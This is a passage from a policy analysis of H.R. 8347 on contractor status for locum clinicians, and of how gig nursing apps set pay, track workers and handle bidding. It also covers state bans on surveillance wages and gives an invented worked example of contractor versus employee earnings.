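Wolfson also says the tax authorities and federal employment regulators have traditionally regarded locum clinicians as contractors. If so, the bill would merely preserve an existing practice. His footnotes for this claim cite blog posts by two staffing companies, not rulings.

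Wolfson is more persuasive about control. A hospital has to check a doctor's credentials, enforce infection rules and make sure someone is on duty at night, and he argues that a judge could mistake these safety measures for an employer's supervision. The Labor Department largely accepts this argument in its new FLSA rule, which doesn't treat legal and safety requirements as evidence of either employee or contractor status. A statute would make that protection permanent, but it would also protect hospitals whose control over doctors went well beyond safety.

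### The industry's figures

Begay's testimony is the fullest account of the locum business. Much of its evidence comes from her own company or its competitors, partly because nobody else collects it. Palagashvili points out that federal labor data does not list locum tenens as an occupation and that no government survey covers it.

Some of the industry's numbers are hard to reconcile. Begay says that 14 percent of US physicians did locum work in 2025. The country has about a million practicing physicians, so that would be about 140,000 people, two and a half times CHG's count for 2024. She also says that an estimated 165,000 physicians have ever done locum work. If both figures are right, most of those physicians worked as locums in 2025. The 14 percent figure comes from a CHG survey, which doctors interested in locum work may have been more likely to answer.

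Wolfson cites another CHG estimate, that locum clinicians handle about 118 million patient visits a year, "as many as one in three U.S. patients". The proportion seems to come from dividing 118 million visits by a population of roughly 340 million, which would be correct only if no patient had more than one visit. The number of visits may also be too high. It would mean more than 2,100 visits a year for each of the 55,872 doctors, or about 40 a week, year-round, and many of these doctors do locum work on top of another job. Visits to locum nurse practitioners and physician assistants could account for some of the total.

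Begay says that 71 percent of locum physicians' jobs are in federally designated Health Professional Shortage Areas, based on CHG's analysis of assignments between July 2022 and June 2024. Shortage areas are not the same as rural areas, so this can be consistent with Wolfson's 27 percent. They are also very common. Wolfson says that 108 million people, nearly a third of the population, live in areas short of primary care, while Palagashvili puts the share at about 20 percent, though both cite the same federal agency in the same week. Begay's figure still suggests that locum work leans toward places with too few clinicians, but it doesn't show how often the locum doctor practiced the specialty that was in short supply.

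CHG also asked 707 locum physicians in 2023 what they would do if they had to become "W-2" employees, named for the tax form employers issue. Nearly three in four said the change would make them less likely to continue locum work, and only a third said they would probably carry on. This is the most direct evidence that contractor status affects supply, but the doctors were only predicting their behavior, and CHG had a stake in the answer. The question also concerned tax status, which H.R. 8347 would not change.

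Begay argues that doctors value contractor status because it lets them choose where and when they work. Sanders and colleagues, who work at the Economic Policy Institute, reply that employers can give payroll staff flexible hours too. Hospitals already do this with "per diem" staff, who are on the payroll but work as needed. Contracting may also appeal to doctors because the tax code allows contractors business deductions and larger retirement contributions. Sanders and colleagues' estimates of what contractors lose start at $6,294 a year, but they cover jobs such as retail sales and truck driving. A cardiologist can bargain for a rate that makes up for missing benefits far more easily than a shop assistant can.

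Begay has better evidence on quality of care. She cites a 2017 study in the medical journal *JAMA* of more than 1.8 million hospital stays by Medicare patients. Deaths within 30 days were about as common under locum internists as under other internists, although the locums' patients stayed longer and their care cost more. A smaller study at a hospital in Toledo, Ohio, found shorter and cheaper stays under locum doctors, with no rise in deaths or readmissions.

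Omar is concerned that temporary staff often get little or no orientation and may not know where supplies are or whom to call. She adds that hospitals assign temporary nurses to the most difficult units. The bill does not cover most of the nurses she has in mind. The *JAMA* study offers some reassurance about doctors, but it does not cover nurse practitioners, physician assistants or nurse anesthetists. It also did not compare locum doctors who were contractors with those who were employees, which is the distinction the bill addresses.

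### Contract work beside ordinary jobs

Palagashvili addressed the concern that contracting is replacing regular medical employment. She used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to count workers in the occupations the bill covers. In 2024, about 1.37 million were employees, slightly more than in 2019, and about 146,000, or roughly one in ten workers, were self-employed. She concluded that independent work exists alongside ordinary jobs and does not displace them.

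That seems right for the country as a whole, but it is less helpful on locum work, because most self-employed clinicians are probably not locums. For example, a doctor who owns a family practice with ten staff counts as self-employed. The survey also classifies people by their main job, so a hospital doctor who does locum shifts on weekends counts as an employee. Palagashvili acknowledges that she is using self-employment as a stand-in.

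The problem affects Palagashvili's suggestion that independent work keeps older clinicians from retiring. More than half of self-employed clinicians are 55 or older, compared with about 22 percent of employees, and more than a quarter are 65 or older, compared with about 8 percent. Her suggestion may well be true of some, but owning a practice used to be the normal career for a doctor and is now much less common, so the self-employed would be older even if no one had ever taken a locum job late in life.

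She also reports that 96.1 percent of self-employed clinicians have health insurance, against 98.7 percent of employees. That makes the self-employed three times as likely to be uninsured, at 3.9 percent against 1.3 percent. Many of the insured must be on Medicare, given their age, and others have coverage through a second job or a spouse's family plan. Their high rate of coverage shows that they are financially comfortable, but it doesn't show that contracting provides benefits.

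Her description of the workforce supports one of the bill's main premises. Almost all of these clinicians have advanced degrees, and they earn several times what a nursing assistant does, so they are much better able to protect their own interests than the workers in most misclassification cases. Omar answers that protections exist "even for highly educated professionals". One example is an hourly nurse practitioner's overtime claim, which is worth a substantial amount of money.

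### What happened in California

Palagashvili's strongest claim is that strict classification laws eliminate work instead of turning contractors into employees. The evidence for this comes largely from California's AB 5, which the legislature passed in September 2019 to extend the ABC test across most of the state's labor law.

In *Assessing the Impact of Worker Reclassification*, Palagashvili, Suarez and colleagues (2024) compared California with fifteen states and the District of Columbia, all of which kept a looser common-law test. Their data run from January 2011 to September 2023. They excluded the occupations that California exempted, using a large language model to help match 109 legal exemptions to the survey's job titles.

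Their method, known as difference-in-differences, compares the change in California with the change elsewhere. If self-employment fell by 12 percent in California and 2 percent in the other states, the method would attribute a fall of about 10 percent to the law. The equation, in simplified form, is:

log(jobs) = β × (California since September 2019) + state effect + month effect + error

The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the month effect removes national ups and downs, leaving β as the estimated effect of AB 5. The estimates are a 10.5 percent fall in self-employment and a 4.4 percent fall in total employment. Ordinary employment fell by 1.7 percent, which is too small to distinguish from chance. If firms had simply moved contractors onto the payroll, ordinary employment should have risen.

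The authors also divided occupations into four groups by how common self-employment was in each before the law.

| Self-employment in 2018 | Change in self-employment | Change in ordinary employment | Change in total employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Second | −6.7% | −11.5% | −10.6% |
| Third | −27.9% | −5.6% | −7.3% |
| Highest | −17.7% | +10.2% | No clear change |

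AB 5 should have had its greatest effect in the occupations with the most contractors. In those occupations, self-employment fell, ordinary employment rose and total employment hardly changed, as the law's supporters had hoped. But the biggest loss of ordinary jobs came in the second group, which had few contractors, so the law should have had little effect there. Something else may have caused that loss, such as a different experience of the pandemic in California. Leaving out the first one or two years of the pandemic gave similar average results, but that doesn't explain the pattern across groups.

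The method also assumes that California and the other states would have followed parallel paths without the law. Palagashvili and colleagues found that the paths before 2019 were not consistently parallel, and they warn that this limits any conclusion about cause. The usual calculation also tends to understate the uncertainty when only one state has the new law, as is the case here. And because the survey records main jobs, the study misses people who freelance on the side, as many locum clinicians do.

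Detailed published rebuttals are hard to find. Bloomberg Law called the economic effect of classification tests "mixed" in the headline of Rebecca Rainey's report on the study, *Punching In* (Rainey, 2024). The Economic Policy Institute supports ABC tests, but Sanders and colleagues do not discuss the California results. The plainest criticism comes from Palagashvili's own institution, the Mercatus Center. Its *The Impact of ABC Tests on Labor Markets*, which promotes a later study of several states, concedes that earlier studies of ABC tests "did not investigate their causal impact". Slides by Palagashvili (2024) on ABC tests in general show self-employment falling by 4 to 9 percent in the first two years, but the long-run fall of 3.33 percent was not statistically significant.

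Her testimony includes few of these cautions. She told the committee that the laws "reduced both self-employment and overall employment", a firmer claim than the 2024 paper supports.

The study also has limited relevance to the bill. AB 5 exempted doctors from the start, so the study excluded them and has no evidence about locum physicians. Begay's account that California covered doctors and later corrected the error is accurate only if it starts with the 2018 court ruling that first imposed the ABC test. Palagashvili ran a separate preliminary analysis of advanced practitioners, who got no exemption. Their self-employment share fell in California after AB 5 and rose in the comparison states, but she gives no figures and advises caution because the California sample is small. Even a solid result would be about a state ABC test, which H.R. 8347 would not remove.

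### The committee vote and after

Owens brought a revised text to the full committee on 21 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8347* (2026) differs from the original in two places. It changes "physician's assistant" to "physician assistant", the profession's usual name, and "such services" to "the provision of such services" in the contract clause. Neither change affects who is covered. The doubt about staffing agencies and the loose one-year limit both remain. The revision came six weeks after the hearing, but its wording does not reflect Wells's testimony or Omar's objections.

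The House Education and Workforce Committee adopted the substitute by voice vote and then approved the bill 18 to 15. The split was almost certainly along party lines, since every Democratic amendment to other bills that went to a recorded vote that day failed 15 to 18, according to the committee Democrats' record of the session. That record lists no Democratic amendment to H.R. 8347, though Democrats could have proposed a rural requirement, a guaranteed choice of employee status or an exception for hourly staff.

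Republican leaders decide whether the full House votes on H.R. 8347. As of early December 2026, the House does not appear to have voted on the bill since the committee approved it, and no senator appears to have introduced a companion bill. In the Senate, H.R. 8347 would normally need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which would require some Democratic support. If it does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it dies, and Owens or another sponsor would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

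## How gig nursing platforms work

Wells's claims about nurses' pay and safety depend partly on how much control the apps have over each shift.

### One shift from start to finish

Wells, Pinto and Spilda follow a nursing assistant in Georgia in *Uber for Nursing* (AI Now Institute, 2026), the sequel on lobbying. Aisha, a pseudonym, works full-time at a long-term care facility and takes extra shifts at nursing homes through ShiftKey.

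Before Aisha can work, she has to upload her certificate, vaccination records, a negative tuberculosis test and a drug screen, and agree to a background check. Software screens her application. In *Uber for Nursing*, Wells and Spilda (2024) studied four platforms (CareRev, Clipboard Health, ShiftKey and ShiftMed) and report that applicants are not interviewed.

Facilities post shifts on the platforms, which use different methods to determine pay. CareRev's software suggests an hourly rate to the facility or adjusts the rate automatically. ShiftKey has workers bid for shifts and recommends bids to them, such as $23.25 or $25.58 an hour for one worker, Aisha. If she asks for too much, the app labels her bid "Fair", and after too many bids it prompts her to accept the facility's default rate, according to the AI Now Institute. Clipboard Health offers some shifts in five-minute "Quick Bid" auctions,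 in which the lowest bid wins and the winner can't cancel. In Proof News's *Nurses Bid for Shifts on AI-Powered Gig Apps*, Wells says she doesn't know whether the facility or the platform sets the lowest rate an app will accept. The companies did not respond to Proof News's requests for comment.

On ShiftKey, scheduling software then approves a worker and notifies her and the facility. Some hospitals instead pick from the available workers by hand.

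A nurse who gets a shift can still lose it if the hospital cancels. Dana, a nurse in St. Louis, told Wells and Spilda that she wakes at five in the morning to find out whether the hospital has canceled. If it cancels more than two hours ahead, CareRev pays her nothing. If it cancels later, she sometimes gets two to four hours' pay.

Workers clock in and out by phone, and ShiftKey requires them to share their location. Some workers told Wells and Spilda that they lost pay because a weak signal kept them from logging in.

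ShiftKey takes $7.97 in fees from each of Aisha's shifts for accident insurance, malpractice insurance, and background checks and similar costs. On an eight-hour shift at $23.25 an hour, faster payment to a debit card costs another $3.72, which brings the total to $11.69, or about 6 percent of her $186.

These fees are too small to explain the lowest earnings in the 2024 report. Ashley, another ShiftKey nursing assistant, averaged $23 an hour, but Wells and Spilda put her take-home pay at roughly $13. She paid $6 a shift in fees at the time, or 75 cents an hour over eight hours, and self-employment tax would take a little over $3 an hour. Wells and Spilda do not itemize the remaining difference of about $6 an hour. Driving and unpaid time spent bidding may account for some of it.

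After the shift, the facility rates the worker's attendance, punctuality and performance. The platform may add its own score. ShiftMed's reliability score depends on how many shifts a worker completes and how early she cancels, and staying late can lower it. Workers with high scores see new shifts sooner, and those with low scores can be suspended. Workers suspect that low scores also bring lower pay offers, but Wells and Spilda do not document this.

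The lack of a manager matters most when something goes wrong. Kristin, who worked through Clipboard Health in Oregon, developed a hernia while moving a patient and couldn't reach anyone at first. By her account, the company refused to pay her for the shift because she had walked out, and deactivated her account for two weeks. A human manager could have made the same decision, but Kristin could have disputed it with them directly.

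### What the "AI" does

CareRev sells hospitals an automated pricing tool called Smart Rates. It launched the tool in June 2023, billing it as the industry's first shift-pricing system based on artificial intelligence (CareRev, 2023). According to CareRev, the tool recommends rates for upcoming shifts using inputs that include how often and how quickly earlier shifts filled, local pay, and the type and length of the shift. Hospital Management, a trade publication, also lists specialty and the weather. These inputs all describe the shift or the local market rather than the individual nurse, although the published lists may be incomplete.

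Hospitals also keep some control over the tool. CareRev's *The smart guide to Smart Rates for healthcare facilities* gives advice on when to accept a suggested rate, and its *Smart Rates FAQ* explains how to turn off the automated version. An algorithm therefore sets the rate at hospitals that leave the automation on and only suggests one for a manager to consider at the others.

The company's description could apply equally well to a sophisticated machine-learning model or to a short formula that raises the rate when similar shifts have gone unfilled and lowers it when they fill quickly.

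When CareRev launched Smart Rates, it said the tool cut labor costs by 18 percent and filled shifts 50 percent faster. In a later release, it reported a fill rate 23 percent higher than for other shifts, and an hourly rate 24 percent lower for the shifts the tool fills. These are company figures, and hospitals may have used the tool on shifts that were easier to fill anyway. If the claim about rates is right, much of the saving probably comes out of nurses' pay, since CareRev says the tool adjusts wages. A 24 percent cut would reduce a $50 hourly rate to $38.

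ShiftMed's best-documented AI feature, ShiftAdvisor, recommends shifts to nurses who have worked at least four shifts through the app (ShiftMed, 2024). It matches shifts to a nurse's preferred days, times, pay and locations. ShiftMed reports that 94 percent of users opt in to self-scheduling, which suggests that nurses like choosing their own shifts but doesn't show that the recommendations are good.

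Wells's statement to Congress that the platforms rely on algorithmic management is well supported. The evidence is good for screening, scheduling, clocking in and rating, but thinner for pay. In *AI, Gig Work, and the Future of Nursing*, a podcast interview with Rodrigo and Hendrix (2026), Wells said the companies use automated systems to set pay, but qualified this with "we believe".

### Staffing agency or bulletin board

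Wells and colleagues identify several differences between the platforms and healthcare staffing agencies.

| | Gig nursing platform | Healthcare staffing agency |
|---|---|---|
| Length of assignment | Usually a single shift | Usually several weeks or months at one facility |
| Human involvement | Little; workers assess the posted shifts themselves | Staff arrange interviews and help judge whether the match is good |
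| Data on the worker | Can include location, attendance, cancellations and ratings | Usually much less detailed |
| Who pays the worker | The platform arranges payment, often to a contractor | The agency, usually as the employer |

The two kinds of company overlap more in job length than the table shows. Aya Healthcare, one of the largest travel nursing agencies, also advertises "per diem" jobs, which nurses work by the day. Both kinds of company make money by keeping part of what the facility pays for a nurse's time.

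Platforms and their supporters often compare the apps to online bulletin boards. Van Wanggaard, a Wisconsin state senator, made this comparison in January 2026 and said that the healthcare provider pays the workers. A Clipboard Health lobbyist told Rhode Island legislators the same month that the platform makes no payments and doesn't negotiate rates.

CareRev tells nurses in its app store listing that they can claim shifts and get paid "all through the app". ShiftKey deducts its fees from workers' pay and charges them to receive the rest sooner. The money ultimately comes from the facility, as it does when nurses work through a staffing agency.

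The comparison to a bulletin board also leaves out that the platforms screen and rate workers and can suspend them for canceling too many shifts. Wells and colleagues are right to reject the comparison for the large platforms.

They overstate their case in two places, though. They say that platforms generally set rates, but Wells doesn't know who sets the lowest rate, and hospitals can decline the rates CareRev suggests. They also say, without citing evidence, that an open shift won't appear on several apps at once, but a nursing home with contracts with two platforms could presumably post the shift on both.

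Rejecting the analogy does not by itself make a platform the nurse's employer, since the nursing home still directs the care she gives.

### Platforms that employ their nurses

ShiftMed and Gale Healthcare Solutions run on-demand nursing apps but hire their workers as employees. Wells's testimony doesn't mention either company. Gale led a coalition that asked the Labor Department to say that most temporary nurses are employees of the agency they work through. Gale had a commercial reason, because rivals that use contractors avoid payroll taxes and unemployment contributions.

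CareRev has used both models. In early 2025 it began advertising that an outside company, People2.0, would be the legal employer of its nurses in California. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that rates gig platforms, calls this a workaround that may satisfy state law while letting CareRev avoid many of an employer's responsibilities.

Hospitals use similar software for their own staff. ShiftMed sells an app that matches a health system's nurses with open shifts across its hospitals (ShiftMed, 2025). Mercy, a Midwestern hospital system, has its own on-demand app, which offers the highest rates for last-minute shifts. Staff in Mercy's gig pool get higher pay but no benefits, according to *Nurse Story*, published by the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses.

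App-based management and contractor status can therefore occur separately:

| | Workers are employees | Company treats workers as contractors |
|---|---|---|
| App assigns and tracks the work | ShiftMed, Gale | ShiftKey, Clipboard Health |
| Older kind of staffing firm | Most travel nursing agencies | Steadfast, until the courts ruled against it |

Wells's argument involves three kinds of problems and needs separate evidence for each. Gig nurses lack overtime pay and unemployment insurance because they are classified as contractors. Automated ratings and chatbots that replace managers result from how a platform runs its app. Working among strangers in an unfamiliar building is a problem of temporary nursing in general, and it existed before the other two.

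ShiftMed is a useful test case because its nurses are employees. Fairwork scored eleven platforms from several industries on a ten-point scale and gave ShiftMed the top score, a two. ShiftMed earned one point for paying at least the minimum wage and one for clear contract terms. It earned none for working conditions, management or worker representation. A missing point means Fairwork couldn't find enough evidence of good practice, so it doesn't prove bad practice.

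The Oxford Internet Institute's *New report reveals best and worst practices in the platform economy* (2025) says that only ShiftMed can ensure the minimum wage after costs, but Fairwork's findings refer to gross pay. The other nursing platforms did not receive Fairwork's point for pay because they could not show that they guarantee a minimum, though many of their workers earn well above it.

Some of the worst accounts in the 2024 interviews come from ShiftMed workers. Crystal, a nurse in New York State, said she often had 30 nursing home residents to look after and rarely had a manager in the building. A nursing assistant learned after a 16-hour double shift that she had to stay another four hours. She called ShiftMed, which told her the facility could require it. ShiftMed's workers are employees, so contractor status cannot be the cause of either problem. Wells and Spilda accept that reclassifying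 gig nurses as employees would not be enough to make the work safe.

### How big the platforms are

Wells told Rodrigo and Hendrix that gig nursing has about a dozen main companies, which began to appear around 2016. She said researchers don't know how many workers or facilities use the apps, but she thinks they are most common in rural, poorer and corporate-owned facilities.

The available figures come mostly from the companies. ShiftKey says it works with 10,000 organizations, ShiftMed reports contracts with 2,000 facilities, and CareRev says it is active in 650. These totals don't show how much work each facility offers. SSM Health, a system of more than two dozen hospitals, filled 21,000 shifts through ShiftMed in one quarter, an average of fewer than ten a day per hospital.

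Tax filings give a firmer indication of what individual facilities spend. A Chicago hospital reported spending more than $2.7 million on CareRev's services in 2023, and a Colorado nursing home reported spending $2.9 million on Kare Technologies in 2022.

The ten most prominent platforms had raised nearly $1.4 billion by April 2026, according to an AI Now Institute tally based mainly on the business database Crunchbase. ShiftMed had raised the most, at $315.3 million, so investors are willing to fund a platform that employs its nurses. ShiftKey followed with $300 million, while Clipboard Health had raised $94.1 million and CareRev $56.5 million.

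Wells and colleagues cite investor valuations of $1.3 billion for Clipboard Health in April 2022, $600 million for CareRev later that year, and $2 billion for ShiftKey in January 2023. The pandemic had recently pushed up demand for temporary nurses, so these figures are a poor guide to what the companies are worth in late 2026.

### The case for the apps

The platforms' main selling point to nurses is control over their hours, and Wells's own research supports it. Of the 29 workers in the 2024 study, 19 planned to continue because they liked the job overall. Two said they would leave healthcare if they couldn't do gig work. Wells told Rodrigo and Hendrix that some nurses wanted extra income on top of a full-time job, while others needed hours that let them take a parent to dialysis or attend a child's school meeting.

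Pay is another attraction. Nursing assistants in the study reported an average of $22 an hour, compared with the $18.33 that Wells and Spilda give for employed assistants. Nurses reported an average of $59, compared with $45.42 for employed nurses.

Taxes and fees reduce that difference for contractors. A nursing assistant on $22 an hour would pay about $1.70 an hour for the employer's half of payroll tax, and ShiftKey's current fees would take about another $1 an hour on an eight-hour shift. That leaves roughly $1 of her $3.67 hourly advantage, before the cost of uniforms and unpaid sick days. A registered nurse on $59 would still be about $8 an hour ahead, so the apps seem a much better deal for registered nurses than for nursing assistants. The comparison is rough because the study's averages include ShiftMed employees, who don't pay the employer's half.

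Some workers also value getting their money right after a shift instead of waiting for payday, even if they have to pay for it.

The platforms help facilities fill shifts. Nurse managers at Mercy used to get up at 4:30 a.m. to find cover, and the app now sends out the open shift instead. Wells and Spilda reply that the country has plenty of nurses but a shortage of jobs they will accept, citing more than 5 million registered nurse licenses and about 3.3 million working registered nurses. Some of the other license holders must be retired or working elsewhere. But if rigid schedules drive nurses away, an app that lets them choose their hours may bring some back.

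There is little survey evidence for the platforms' case, and no one appears to have published a representative survey of gig nurses. ShiftMed's own figures show nurses at health systems using its internal scheduling app going from four extra shifts a month to eight, but those nurses are the hospitals' own staff. Rick Gundrum, a Wisconsin state representative, told an advisory council that most platform nurses have other full-time jobs and want to be contractors, but he cited no study.

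ShiftMed and Gale let employees choose their shifts, so nurses' demand for flexible hours is not in itself a reason to make them contractors. Some nurses could still get less work as employees, because a platform that owes overtime after 40 hours has a reason to stop offering shifts to someone who has already worked 38.

### The 2024 interviews

Wells and Spilda carried out the 2024 study as part of Fairwork. Between November 2023 and September 2024, they interviewed 29 people who had worked through CareRev, Clipboard Health, ShiftKey or ShiftMed. The interviewees were 15 registered nurses and 14 nursing assistants in 16 states. All but two were women, and their average age was 33. The study included no licensed practical nurses, although the platforms also use them.

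The researchers found participants on LinkedIn and through snowball sampling, in which participants refer others. They paid each participant a small sum and interviewed them by video call for about an hour. They then anonymized the transcripts and sorted the answers by theme.

This method is good for learning how the apps work and what can go wrong. Screenshots and the companies' published fees support parts of the workers' accounts. If several nurses describe having a shift canceled just as they pull into the hospital parking lot, there is little reason to doubt that it happens.

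The interviews can't show how common these problems are. Wells and Spilda say they lack the evidence to tell whether their participants are representative, and Fairwork says its interviews show that problems exist but not how often they occur. Thirteen of the 29 workers reported taking excessive risks with their own health and safety. Even if the workers had been chosen at random, that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 28 to 62 percent.

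It is hard to say whether the sample leans toward satisfied or dissatisfied workers. People with complaints may have been more willing to talk. But Fairwork required at least three months on a platform, which excluded anyone who quit early after a bad experience, and about two-thirds of the participants had used the apps for two years or more.

The report also has some errors in its details. Ashley is 31 and lives in Pennsylvania in the main text, but is 35 and in Indiana in the list of participants. Kristin is a nursing assistant in one place and a nurse in the other. These errors make individual stories harder to rely on, but they don't undermine the main findings.

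Wells's testimony was less balanced than the 2024 report. She left out the higher hourly rates and the 19 workers who planned to continue. She said that "some gig nurses" had reported working while sick, whereas the report describes one case, Kristin's. She also attributed a quotation about inadequate care to "a nurse on Clipboard Health," but the report dates that quotation to a day when the only participant interviewed was a nursing assistant.

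The study combines ShiftMed's employees with contractors on the other three platforms, which is its biggest weakness for the debate over contractor status. Wells and Spilda don't say how many of the 13 workers who reported excessive risks were on ShiftMed, and they interviewed no staff or agency nurses for comparison. Their figures therefore can't show whether contractors face more danger than employed gig nurses, or than other nurses in the same buildings.

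## Different pay for the same shift

Two nursing assistants can work the same night in the same nursing home, through the same app, for different hourly rates. Wells told the committee about such gaps and, within a few lines, also raised bidding and the use of nurses' personal data. These are separate practices, and the evidence for them varies. The companies' own advertising supports at least one, while at least one other has no evidence behind it.

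### Four ways for pay to differ

| Practice | How it works | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand-based rates | The rate for a shift moves with how hard the shift is to fill. Every nurse who looks at the same moment sees the same rate | CareRev, through Smart Rates |
| Bidding | Nurses name the rate they would accept, and lower bids beat higher ones | ShiftKey, and Clipboard Health for its Quick Bid shifts |
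| Different displayed rates | Two nurses look at the same shift at the same moment and see different rates | Wells reports varying rates on gig platforms in general, without naming one |
| Personal-data rates | Software sets a nurse's rate from information about her, such as the lowest pay she has accepted before | No nursing platform, as far as anyone has shown |

Demand-based rates and bidding can by themselves explain the unequal pay Wells describes. A nurse who books a Friday shift on Monday may earn less than one who takes another opening on the same shift on Thursday, after the software has raised the rate. Bidding can widen the gap. On 18 April 2026, Clipboard Health's app listed eleven gig nursing assistants for one shift at a for-profit facility in Washington, D.C., and advertised five more places, according to Wells and colleagues. If the facility had filled all the places by auction,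 sixteen people could have done the same job at many different rates, even if the software used no data about them except their bids.

Clipboard Health's Quick Bid auctions are private, so a nurse has to guess what her rivals will offer. Suppose she would work for $20 an hour but thinks nobody else will go below $24. Her best bid is just under $24. If she expects a lot of competition, or badly needs the shift, she will bid closer to $20. So even if nobody looks at her bank balance, the auction can push her toward the lowest rate she would accept.

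Bidding also gives the platform a record of each worker's bids. If ShiftKey based its recommended bids on what a worker had accepted before, bidding would become pricing based on personal data. No published record appears to show whether two assistants looking at the same shift see the same recommended bids.

### Dubal's argument

*On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, by the legal scholar Veena Dubal (2023), draws on legal analysis and several years of ethnographic research. Gig workers produce data whenever they log in, wait, accept a job or turn one down. Dubal argues that companies can feed this data into formulas that give each worker a different and changing rate, a system she compares to gambling. The worker can't see the formula, so she can't predict her pay or tell whether working harder will raise it. The company can use this uncertainty to steer her, and may pay her as little as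 the system calculates she will take.

Her objection is therefore partly about low pay and partly about fairness. LPE Project's *The House Always Wins*, which summarizes the argument, asks what makes pay fair when equally skilled people earn different amounts for doing the same work for the same company at the same time. A driver who earned well under the formula would still have this complaint.

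Dubal's definition is broad. Pixel Envy's *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination in the Gig Economy* quotes her as saying that the formulas use "granular data on location, individual behavior, demand, supply, and other factors". Demand and supply can also lead to an ordinary rate increase for a hard-to-fill shift, which isn't discriminatory if every nurse gets it. Wells used a narrower definition in Congress, in which nurses' personal data determines their wages.

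Campaigners prefer the near-synonym "surveillance wages." The privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) describes it as paying workers differently for the same work based on their personal data. The related term "surveillance pay" can cover more. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) applies it to the use of monitoring data in payroll, including for automatic deductions and bonus eligibility rules.

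According to Dubal, personalized pay is legal in the United States as long as it doesn't break minimum wage or antidiscrimination laws, Fordham Law News reports. Those laws mainly protect employees, but making gig nurses employees would not end personalized pay. Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* makes this point about Uber and Lyft, which could still vary pay above the minimum wage if their drivers were employees.

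### What the nursing evidence supports

Wells's wording on personal data has become more cautious. In December 2024, she and Spilda wrote that the industry's personalized pay structures "create" algorithmic wage discrimination, and that apps "may" set pay based on what a nurse accepted last time, how often she bids, or how much debt she has. In her May 2026 interview with Rodrigo and Hendrix, Wells described "a real fear" of the practice, and in June she told Congress that opaque pay "could" enable it.

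"Could" is the right word, because the 29 interviews can show that pay varies and that nurses don't know why, but not how the platforms set it. Each nurse sees only what the app shows her. Wells and colleagues strengthen the case a little by quoting Nina DiSalvo, who says that companies can use signs of financial trouble, such as a payday loan, to work out how little an applicant might accept. Her claim makes the fear reasonable, but it is about employers in general and isn't evidence about ShiftKey or Clipboard Health.

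The interviews are mixed on pay levels. Fourteen of the 29 workers said they couldn't make a living from the apps alone, though this partly reflects how many shifts they could get. Two had no health insurance. Wells and Spilda say four earned so little that they qualified for Medicare or Medicaid, but Medicare depends mainly on age or disability, so only the Medicaid cases are good evidence of low income. Ashley, the ShiftKey assistant whose $23 an hour shrank to about $13, said some days felt like a race to the bottom. She spent unpaid time each month updating her profile, looking through shifts, bidding and sending messages about errors in her wages.

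Yet Ashley's $23 was more than she had earned as a substitute teacher, and gig workers in the study had higher average hourly rates than employed staff. The employed staff seem to have noticed the difference, as one gig worker heard colleagues mutter that she should do a task because she was "making the big bucks".

Wells tells Congress that bidding is "a race to the bottom", which is a claim about a trend. Testing that claim would require winning bids for similar shifts over months or years, which the interviews don't provide.

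No audit, lawsuit or leaked document from 2026 appears to show a nursing platform setting pay from personal data. The legal disputes that Wells and Spilda describe are about unpaid wages and overtime. They include a $2.2 million settlement that Clipboard Health agreed to in California in 2022. The Federation of American Scientists calls algorithmic pay-setting "established" in app-based work, but an algorithm can set pay without using any information about the worker, as CareRev's appears to do.

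### State bans on individualized pay

Colorado came close to banning the practice a week before Wells testified, through House Bill 26-1210, which covered wages as well as prices. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026), the bill would have stopped companies from using automated systems to set an individual worker's wage from "surveillance data", meaning data about personal characteristics, behavior or biometrics that a company gets by observing workers or making inferences about them. It would have applied to Uber and Lyft, the Miami Herald (2026) reported, so classifying workers as contractors would not have exempted a company.

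The bill would probably have allowed nursing apps to run a plain auction, since the nurse names her own rate. A recommended bid based on her earlier bids would have been much harder to defend.

Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill on 2 June. Colorado Newsline's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026) reports that he found it too broad and feared it would discourage discounts. According to Colorado Politics (2026), he also said that another measure, Senate Bill 26-189, would give workers more transparency when an automated tool leads to an unfair wage. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* (2026) had urged the veto, arguing that the bill might restrict common and beneficial pay tools. EPIC replied that the bill's exemptions for consumer discounts were carefully drafted, which addresses Polis's concern about discounts but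 not the Chamber's concern about pay tools.

So far, shoppers have gained more legal protection than workers. New Jersey banned surveillance pricing in July, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). New York's legislature sent its governor a bill against individualized consumer prices, which would make New York the third state with such a ban, according to Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*. A separate New York bill, the State Senate's *An act to amend the labor law* (2026), would prohibit surveillance wages. It went to the Senate's labor committee in February.

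### A worked example

This example is invented, but its rates are close to the averages in the 2024 interviews. A nursing home posts six eight-hour shifts in one week on a bidding app at $25 an hour. A nursing assistant wins all six by bidding $22. The platform charges her $8 a shift, about what ShiftKey takes, and she spends half an hour per shift on unpaid bidding and paperwork. Another assistant, employed by the home at $18.50 an hour, works the same 48 hours and gets overtime after 40.

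| | App contractor | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| Regular pay | 48 × $22 = $1,056 | 40 × $18.50 = $740 |
| Overtime | None | 8 × $27.75 = $222 |
| Platform fees | −$48 | None |
| Social Security and Medicare taxes | −$142 | −$74 |
| Left before income tax | $866 | $888 |
| Hours, including unpaid time | 51 | 48 |
| Left per hour | About $17.00 | About $18.50 |

The contractor's tax is 15.3 percent of 92.35 percent of her earnings after fees, which is how the federal self-employment tax works.

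The contractor's hourly rate is $3.50 higher than the employee's, but she ends the week $22 behind and has given up three more hours. Without the overtime premium on her last eight hours, the employee would take home about $820, roughly $45 less than the contractor. The contractor's winning bid has a larger effect than overtime. At the posted $25, she would have kept about $989, so undercutting her rivals cost her about $124.

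Overtime may never arise for an assistant who takes a single Saturday shift on top of another job. At the same rates, she would keep about $144 for the shift, compared with the employee's $137. Counting her extra half hour, the two earn almost the same per hour.

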